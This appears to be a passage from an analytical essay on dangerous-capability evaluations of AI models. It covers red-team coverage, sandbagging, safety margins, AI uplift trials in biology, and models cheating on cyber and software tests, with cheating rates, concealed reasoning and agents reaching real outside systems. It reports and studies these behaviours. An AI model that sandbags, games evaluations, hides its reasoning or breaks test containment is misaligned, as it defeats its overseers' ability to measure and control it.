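The contest is also a rare measurement of how good a red team is. Developers who hire specialists to test a version of a model for some weeks usually learn only what the specialists found. In the contest, the organisers knew what there was to find, and a team of researchers missed half of it despite having 160 hours, automated tools for reading transcripts and access to the models' internals.

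Some invented numbers show how little such a search can prove. Suppose that there is an even chance that a model offers some dangerous route, and that a specialist would find an existing route once in every 1,000 hours on average. A team with 160 hours would then have about a 15% chance of finding it. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the route exists falls from 50% only to

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%.

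To bring it down to 9%, the team would need a 90% chance of finding a route if one exists, which would take about 2,300 hours of searching. Ten thousand equally skilled users who each spent one hour would almost certainly find it.

Red teams are limited by skills, tools and access as well as time. A biologist who can't write software may never give the model the tools it needs, and a programmer may not notice that an answer about biology is unusually good. A team without fine-tuning access can't show what an actor who has the weights could do. A report that a red team found nothing should therefore state the team's hours, skills, tools and access. The finding would be stronger evidence if the developer had secretly included a model with a known hidden ability in the exercise and the team had found that ability.

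### When elicitation bounds the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* asks when evaluators can treat an elicited score as an upper bound. The score could be too low because people might get more out of the model than the evaluators did, or because the model might perform better in use than in the test without anyone's help, for instance if it sandbagged the test.

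When the threat is people, the developer uses a red team to stand in for the unknown attackers, and must argue that the team is at least as dangerous by comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. The team can't match the whole open-source community, but it can read about better techniques the community publishes, so it keeps up with terrorists who do the same.

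That reasoning holds only if the developer repeats the test as techniques improve and can act on the result. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can do both, but one that has published them can only repeat the test, because it can't withdraw the model. The reasoning also applies only to attackers who rely on published methods, which leaves out a state with good researchers of its own.

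A developer can argue either that a model isn't sandbagging or that training has removed the sandbagging. Evidence that it isn't sandbagging includes scores that follow the trend of earlier models and failures on the tasks one would expect to be hard. Redwood Research considered the models of its time barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. Taylor and colleagues list more recent evidence that models can recognise tests and imitate weaker systems. Cedar produced no suspicious-looking transcripts, although people had trained it to behave that way.

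The claim that training has removed sandbagging depends on three conditions, and the experiments with locked models show how each can fail.

- The model must also sandbag on the tasks used for training. Redwood's example is a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags on just one of the test tasks never does so in training, so nothing corrects it. Oak hid a single skill in this way.
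- The training must penalise underperformance. It won't if the people giving demonstrations are worse at the task than the model, as with the weak demonstrations that Greenblatt and colleagues used. Even skilled demonstrators can mislead. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as humans did, so copying human habits might make them worse.
- The penalty must change the behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries, and a model might avoid ever trying its best strategies. Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics models had a milder version of this problem, because they so rarely stumbled on a right answer.

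Redwood Research suggests that people could get around deliberate avoidance by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does, but this works only for strategies people can think of. Experiments with locked models have a similar limit. They can show whether a method recovers an ability researchers have already seen, but not whether a model has abilities nobody has brought out.

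### Safety margins

Evaluators always miss some of a model's capabilities, so a developer can choose to act at a capability level below the dangerous one. Davidson and colleagues call the gap between the two levels a safety buffer. The idea is hard to object to, but someone has to decide how large the buffer should be.

Compute-equivalent gain offers one way to choose it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, 200 times the training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 percentage points, or about 8.7 points for each tenfold increase. Suppose that scores on a dangerous-capability test rose at the same rate with compute, and that the test's threshold was 50%.

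| Gain the developer allows for | Margin | Score at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6 points | 44% |
| 20 times | 11 points | 39% |
| 400 times | 23 points | 27% |

The last row assumes that an attacker combines two enhancements worth 20 each and that their effects multiply. Davidson and colleagues say they don't know how much enhancements add up to, or how the gains change as models grow. The slope also differs from test to test. So a developer could defend any of the three rows, and each would lead to quite different decisions about the same model.

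Measured gaps in capability vary too much to show how large a safety margin should be. OpenAI found at most four more points after its main training run on cybersecurity, while Naptime added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score. A margin below a 50% threshold can't exceed 50 points, so it could not have covered Naptime's gain. A very large margin also has the drawbacks that Gekker and colleagues describe for overly strict evaluations.

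Evaluators can measure the margin more directly by having a second team, with fresh ideas and a fixed budget, try to beat their score on the held-out tasks using the same model. If the second team gains 2 points in a month, a margin of 6 looks reasonable, but if it gains 15, the first result wasn't reliable enough to support a decision. Developers could also retest older models with current techniques to see how far their earlier estimates fell short. The margin for a closed model has to last only until the next round of testing, while the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every technique that anyone invents for as long as people use the weights.

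## Whether skills and materials still limit biological misuse

A safety margin on a test score makes sense only if a higher score brings someone closer to causing harm. In hacking it often does, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself. In biology a person still has to do the physical work, and many argue that written knowledge is not enough, because tacit knowledge, materials, equipment and facilities would remain scarce however good the advice became.

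A model can't supply the last three. It can list what a laboratory needs, but it can't make a supplier deliver or a university grant access. Musheno, writing for CSIS, accepts that models give sophisticated laboratory guidance but adds that they can't yet replace biological materials and physical experiments.

It is harder to say whether tacit knowledge still limits misuse, because the term covers several skills. A model can do little to improve a person's steadiness with instruments. If it can read photographs, it can help more with judging whether cells look healthy. Working out why an experiment failed is mostly reasoning, so a model might do that well. This skill is essential and nobody can get it from a textbook alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The user also has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, which is difficult for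 a beginner with any source of advice.

### What knowledge tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known attempt to measure troubleshooting skill. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built it with 57 expert virologists, and its 322 multiple-choice questions cover practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, Hindustan Times reports, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own.

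The experts may know a good deal more than their 22% score suggests, and the models' lead may be smaller than it looks. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will score about 22%, and someone who is right 90% of the time will score 53%.

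The questions also come from experts and use their vocabulary, while a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant virology knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report also leaves out all questions with images, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full test.

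### Novices working on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to beginners in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the attacker taxonomy, and "in silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, typically did one longer task each under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

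Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times the original rate. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that number is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not of accuracy.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without them. The expert baseline was 22.2%, although experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI models scored 25.3%.

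Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the searching that models would have helped with. If so, a person who already has the right paper gains less from a model than the average result suggests. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

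Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. A novice could close that gap by copying the model's answer if the task only requires a written answer, but not if it requires laboratory work. Trusting a wrong answer also has worse consequences in the laboratory, and novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure.

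### Written protocols

Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, is closer to real work than answering questions. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. The difference in success rates depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group succeeded, the model group's rate would be 34%, and if half succeeded, it would be 82%.

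AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where any score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Its researchers checked the scale by trying selected AI-written protocols in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. These trials are better evidence than a grader's opinion. They show that the instructions can work, but not that the non-experts who obtained them could have followed them.

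AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

### The Active Site trial

Until 2026, public laboratory trials were very small or very short. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted one common but complex task, using either an AI system and the internet or the internet alone.

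*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison with 153 people over eight weeks. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public.

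An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The model group could use every frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they learned which group they were in.

They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use as a tool. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes accurately and quantifying genetic material.

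Participants received objectives but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers blocked email and messaging and forbade study outside the sessions. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
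| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for models at least this large if the models made no difference. Only the last row is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. That result deserves some caution because it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because the researchers tested several tasks in two ways.

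Other results also suggested that the model helped. The model group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI models help at all at about 86%. This analysis carries less weight than the registered one because they chose it after the trial, but it uses more of the data.

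The results from the different kinds of study are easier to compare as odds ratios. The first ratio and the last two here can be calculated from the percentages already given.

| What participants had to produce | Odds ratio, models against internet only |
|---|---|
| Answers to the Virology Capabilities Test | 7.1 |
| Answers and code across eight sets of tasks | 4.2 |
| A feasible written protocol | 4.7 |
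| Living cells | 1.8 |
| The whole core sequence | 0.8 |

The benefit is much smaller when people have to produce something physical. The studies had different participants and tasks, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the laboratory work itself.

### What the trial rules out

Models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. The model group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval implies a rate of about 2% to 17% for the model group. This is hard to reconcile with the increase the trial was designed to detect, from 18.8% to 40.4%, or with the median forecast of 27% for the model group that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet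 Lab Skill Uplift*.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a doubling.

The estimate for a single task could also matter more than it seems to. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of success overall, and argues that help with some of the steps leaves the total extremely low. But gains compound too, as the chances did in the four-step theft example. If a model multiplied the chance of every step by 1.42, each step would succeed 71% of the time and the total would rise from 0.8% to 9%. If it helped with only three of the seven,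 the total would reach about 2%. Much therefore depends on whether models help a little with every step or a lot with a few. In the trial, small gains at most steps did not lead to more completed sequences, but nine successes are too few to settle the question.

Several conditions of the trial also differ from those a real actor would face.

| Condition in the trial | What might differ for a real actor | Likely error in the measured success rate |
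|---|---|---|
| Organisers supplied materials and a laboratory | The actor has to obtain both | Too high |
| Tasks were separate and partly simplified | The actor has to join them into one project | Too high |
| 156 hours, with no study at home | The actor may have months | Too low |
| No help from other people | The actor may know a specialist | Too low |
| General-purpose models from mid-2025 | The actor may have newer models or specialised tools | Too low |

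The difference in the third row is large: six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, nearly seven times what the participants had. More time would presumably raise the success rates of both groups, so it could widen or narrow the gap between them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why good answers did not become results

Beginners may lack the manual skill for the work, the models may have given bad advice, or the participants may have used good models badly. It matters which explanation is right because better models would fix bad advice but would not improve beginners' manual skill.

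There is good evidence that the models gave some bad advice. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones no more often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

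In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that accuracy rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and that a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where an earlier one had recommended the wrong ones. The quality of the models therefore partly limited the novices in 2025, and that limit has since weakened.

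The evidence that participants used the models badly is mixed. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although AISI found that by mid-2025 models could beat experts at troubleshooting from images. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully, which differs from what AISI saw in its internal studies. The estimated effect of heavier use was positive, but the interval was too wide to distinguish a benefit from none.

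Better advice might still not improve laboratory results, and only another trial would show whether it does. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. METR (2026), in a post by one of the first trial's authors, proposes running such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the first trial was under way. That trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test, but the post identifies skilled staff as the main shortage. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

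The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, so it suits closed models better than open-weight ones.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some of the disagreement concerns what past weapons programmes show. Olvera notes that this work has historically been done by teams with decades of experience and institutional support, and takes this as evidence that hands-on skill is hard to replace. Zhang and colleagues accept much the same history. Citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 work among others, they describe specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, but argue that models may be lowering it.

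Both sides agree that expertise was scarce in past programmes, but they disagree about whether software can now replace it. History can't settle this, because nobody in those programmes had an AI model to consult. Large programmes also tend to have large aims, so their difficulties don't show the minimum skill a smaller project would need.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying too heavily on potential attackers' inexperience as a defence. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Olvera replies, in effect, that these foundational skills are hard too, quoting a scientist who calls even pipetting, the routine measuring of small volumes, "mystical".

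In the Active Site trial, so few participants met the pipetting standard at first that the organisers added an easier one on the second day so that people could move on to other tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. More than nine in ten participants did not complete the core sequence, although virologists had expected far more of them to do so.

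However, over half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five people in that group completed the whole core sequence without a teacher or an AI model.

The results suggest that the limit is mainly practice time rather than an absolute barrier. Someone with eight weeks to practice will probably fail, but someone with a year might succeed. An evaluator who writes "the actor lacks tacit knowledge" in a threat profile should therefore also state how long the actor has to acquire it and whether anyone can demonstrate the techniques.

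### Trained users and outside help

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of models on how well participants grew cells, but nearly all the participants had very little experience. Studies of expert teams are harder to run because, as METR points out, experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

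Research published in August 2026 gives some idea of what AI models add for people who already have skills and a laboratory. According to CSIS, researchers used models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate designs for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, none of which the novices in Active Site's trial would have had outside the trial.

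An evaluation should therefore state whether its assumed actor includes someone with training, can consult or hire a specialist, and has a laboratory or can use someone else's. Zhang observes in the taxonomy of attackers that automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials each rest on different assumptions about the actor. Hong and colleagues stated clearly that they studied people working alone, without human guidance, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so the 5.2% does not apply to a group with one experienced biologist or to a beginner with no laboratory.

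### Why nuclear material is a firmer limit

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning suitably enriched uranium or plutonium, which cannot be produced without large industrial facilities, however good the advice. An ordinary person has almost no chance of obtaining it, so their chance of building a weapon stays close to zero even if a model makes every other step certain. Biological material, by contrast, can multiply from a small sample. The biological trials did not test whether access to materials limits misuse in the same way, because the organisers supplied them.

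The limit is much looser for a state that already has reactors or enrichment plants. According to CSIS's summary of Allison and Herzog's 2025 paper on proliferation, models could help such a state with simulation, design decisions, procurement and passing on specialised knowledge. AI might also make a secret programme harder to detect. It may also help inspectors, since the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning for satellite images and other monitoring data.

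Nobody can run a randomised trial of this argument about what models could do, but it does suggest whom to test. Quizzing amateurs on nuclear physics would reveal little about the danger, however much a model raised their scores, because a lack of knowledge is not what stops them. Testing engineers in a country with a civilian nuclear industry would be more informative, but the evaluator would also have to assume that the nuclear material stays where inspectors can account for it.

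## When a model breaks the limits set by the test

Active Site's trial depended on participants getting no outside help, and tests of a model working alone depend on similar rules. The evaluator assumes the model will use only the permitted tools, reach only the permitted parts of a network, and solve the task roughly as its designers intended.

The limits set by a test are also resource assumptions, but here the model itself may find the workaround. For example, a model may find the hidden string of a capture-the-flag exercise in a solution posted online. It then gets full marks without breaking into anything, so its score overstates its ability to do so. The same run is also evidence that the model can find and use information the evaluators never meant it to have.

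Barnett and Thiergart caution that a capability shown in one context may not carry over to another. This is much more of a concern when the model used a forbidden shortcut. A model that passes a ten-hour programming task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring will probably pass other tasks with the same flaw, however long they are, but may fail ten-hour tasks without it.

### Three time horizons for one model

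In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software task suite. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate therefore depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

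| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the model complete within the rules? |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do when it keeps to the rules? |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long a task can it get the scorer to accept, by any route? |

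METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits anyone who plans to rely on the model's work, because a program that passes its tests without doing its job is no use to them. But the resulting time horizon may be too low when it is used to claim that a model can't do something, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might raise the time horizon without any change in the model's ability.

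Discarding the runs would be fair if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs contain too many tasks it found manageable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as success matters most where an automatic check decides whether to accept work, because a model that can fool the check can do damage there. But passing a flawed 270-hour test is poor evidence that a model can do 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, of engineering.

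Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one long task. It solves the task properly four times, fails once without cheating, and cheats five times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, those five runs could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the model's success rate within the rules would have been between 40% and 90%. The 80% figure assumes, without support from the data, that those five runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other five.

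METR did not consider any of its three horizons robust. Its suite has too few long tasks to measure horizons of this length. Only five of the 228 tasks take a skilled human 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Estimates above 16 hours depend mostly on extending a curve.

A simplified example shows how unstable this is. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks, and that the rate falls in a straight line as task length rises on a logarithmic scale. It reaches 50% at about 32 hours. If the evaluator now accepts one more ten-hour task in every ten, the rate for those tasks becomes 70%, the line falls half as steeply, and it reaches 50% at 1,000 hours. (METR fits an S-shaped curve, which has the same weakness.)

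The scoring rule can also affect how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure. METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would be far above 16 hours under either of the other rules.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. I find the conclusion plausible, but METR did not draw it from the time horizon measurement. A trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and the scores came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the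 review did not change its conclusions.

### How often models take unintended routes

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models attempt to cheat on its cyber tasks without being prompted to do so. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

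AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which also gives the count for GPT-5.4. The other counts are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt, out of 475 | Rate |
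|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance alone would give each rate a margin of error of two to three percentage points either way. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the order of models with similar rates may not be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods have a substantial influence.

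The rates are lower bounds because AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the runs, and the monitor may have missed some attempts. If it caught 80% of them and never flagged an innocent run, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 14.1 / 0.8, or about 17.6%. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and this matters because false alarms push the measured rate up. Let s be the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches and f the share of innocent runs that it flags by mistake. Then

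true rate = (detected rate − f) / (s − f).

If the detection method caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 12%, below the measured 14.1%. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound only if false alarms were rare.

Evaluators can't rely on models' own accounts of their behaviour. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

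These are rates of attempted cheating, and they don't show how much cheating raised any score. AISI's staff read transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Manual review takes time, and AISI expects it to become less reliable as models find shortcuts that are harder to recognise.

### Realism against containment

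An evaluator can remove many unintended routes by cutting off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have that access. The decision about whether to allow it became more urgent in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that agents in several organisations' cybersecurity tests acted on real outside systems, and that Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations for several weeks.

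AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents internet access so that test conditions would reflect what a capable human attacker could do, including downloading tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Removing internet access makes the test safer, but it also makes r₀ less generous than the bundles in R, so a failure no longer supports a claim about R. Some successes become easier to trust, because the model can't have looked up the answer. Both effects can lower the score, so somebody has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with the internet and 45% without it. If it had looked up the answers to the other 15%, then 45% is the better estimate of its skill. But if those tasks were attacks that needed a tool anyone can download, 60%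 is the better estimate of the danger.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while an evaluation runs, and a reassessment of how AISI designs its evaluations and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work. It had already said in August that staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and that it would check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Checking the tasks should also make the scores more reliable. By mid-November, AISI had listed no further posts about the test environment.

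AI companies have further restricted internet access. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the company removed live internet access from all its internal agent evaluations until it is confident that it can control and track what the agents do. It will move some evaluations offline, making them less representative, and discontinue others, losing their results. OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

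InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations in an October open letter to keep models with cyberattack capabilities offline by default. For models that stay connected, the signatories want permissions to take account of how poorly anyone can predict the models' behaviour.

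One compromise is Ava Callegari's proposal to test in stages, described in Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to closely monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases. Copies can restore much of what an attacker would look up or download, so staged testing seems better than a choice between full access and none. Copies are less good at reproducing live services that change daily, or people who can be persuaded to help.

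Rules given to the model are not enough to contain it at any of these stages. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government advises testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also tells them to limit permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

### Four kinds of result

Even a carefully built test can give a model an unintended advantage. AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A configuration error had let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. AISI disclosed this error with the results, so readers can treat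 the successes as good evidence that the two Astra models can attack such a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

A report should separate four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Intended success | The model reached the goal within the rules | The skill that the task measures |
| Unintended success | It reached the goal by a forbidden or unforeseen route | Its ability to find and use that route |
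| Failure | The task worked, but the model did not reach the goal | The model's limits under those conditions |
| Invalid run | A fault in the test prevented a fair result | The test, not the model's skill |

Suppose that 100 runs produce 40 intended successes, 15 unintended successes, 35 failures and 10 invalid runs. The model succeeded within the rules in 44% of the 90 valid runs, and by any means in 61%. If the evaluator also discards the unintended successes, the rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%. With all four counts, a reader can calculate whichever rate suits the decision, which isn't possible from the 53% alone.

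When a model succeeds in an unintended way, the evaluator should also note whether the same route would exist outside the test. A flaw in the scoring software would not help someone attack a hospital, but tricking an employee into revealing a password is an obvious route for an attacker, even if the test's rules forbid it. If a model succeeds by such a trick, the evaluator should count the success when estimating the danger, but not as skill at finding software flaws. Evaluators should record failed attempts at forbidden shortcuts as failures, but count them separately, because a stronger model might make them work.

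If a task cannot be solved by the intended route, runs on it are invalid and should not be counted as failures. AISI found one such task in its own cyber evaluations after a model kept trying to get around it. Evaluators should decide what makes a run invalid before they see the scores, as with the trade-offs in elicitation.

They also need to know which runs a fault affected, and may discover the fault only months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that every evaluation leave a record like the one software companies keep when they change a live system, showing which version ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed.

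## How military intelligence has misjudged enemy constraints

AI evaluators can fix a faulty test and rerun the model with more tokens or tools, an option intelligence analysts seldom have. Analysts estimate what a foreign army or weapons programme can do from fragments of evidence, the other side hides its work, and the event in question may happen only once. But they have long claimed that an enemy could not do something because it lacked something it needed, and the archives now show what they assumed and what the enemy was doing at the time.

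### Torpedoes in shallow water

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before its rudders bring it back up to running depth. Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, so a torpedo dropped there in the ordinary way would hit the bottom.

In February 1941 Admiral Stark, the head of the US Navy, wrote to Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, about nets to protect ships from torpedoes. His letter, the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), gives 75 feet as the minimum depth of water for a successful torpedo drop and 150 feet as the desirable depth. It also describes the British attack on the Italian fleet at Taranto three months earlier, in water 84 to 90 feet deep. A naval court of inquiry, whose findings the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) published, found that the best professional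 opinion in the United States and Britain had considered a torpedo attack in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's impracticable.

Besides the harbour's depth, the arguments against torpedo nets included their weight and the space they took up, about 200 yards of a crowded harbour. According to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the district commandant, Admiral Bloch, cited the 45-foot depth among his reasons for not recommending them, and Kimmel agreed to wait for a lighter type.

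The Japanese navy had run into the same limit. In exercises in 1939, its torpedoes buried themselves in the mud of a bay, and engineers spent two years on the problem, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015). Flying lower and slower helped, but not enough. The engineers solved the problem with a pair of small, gyroscope-controlled fins that kept the torpedo from rolling as it fell. A torpedo that enters the water upright can immediately use its rudders to pull its nose up, but if it has rolled onto its side, the same rudder movement sends it off course.

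| Conditions of the drop | Depth of the first plunge |
|---|---|
| Open sea, ordinary drop | 150 feet |
| Very low and slow, summer 1941 | About 66 feet |
| With the new fins, September 1941 | About 39 feet |
| With the new fins, around the start of November, most drops | 33 feet |

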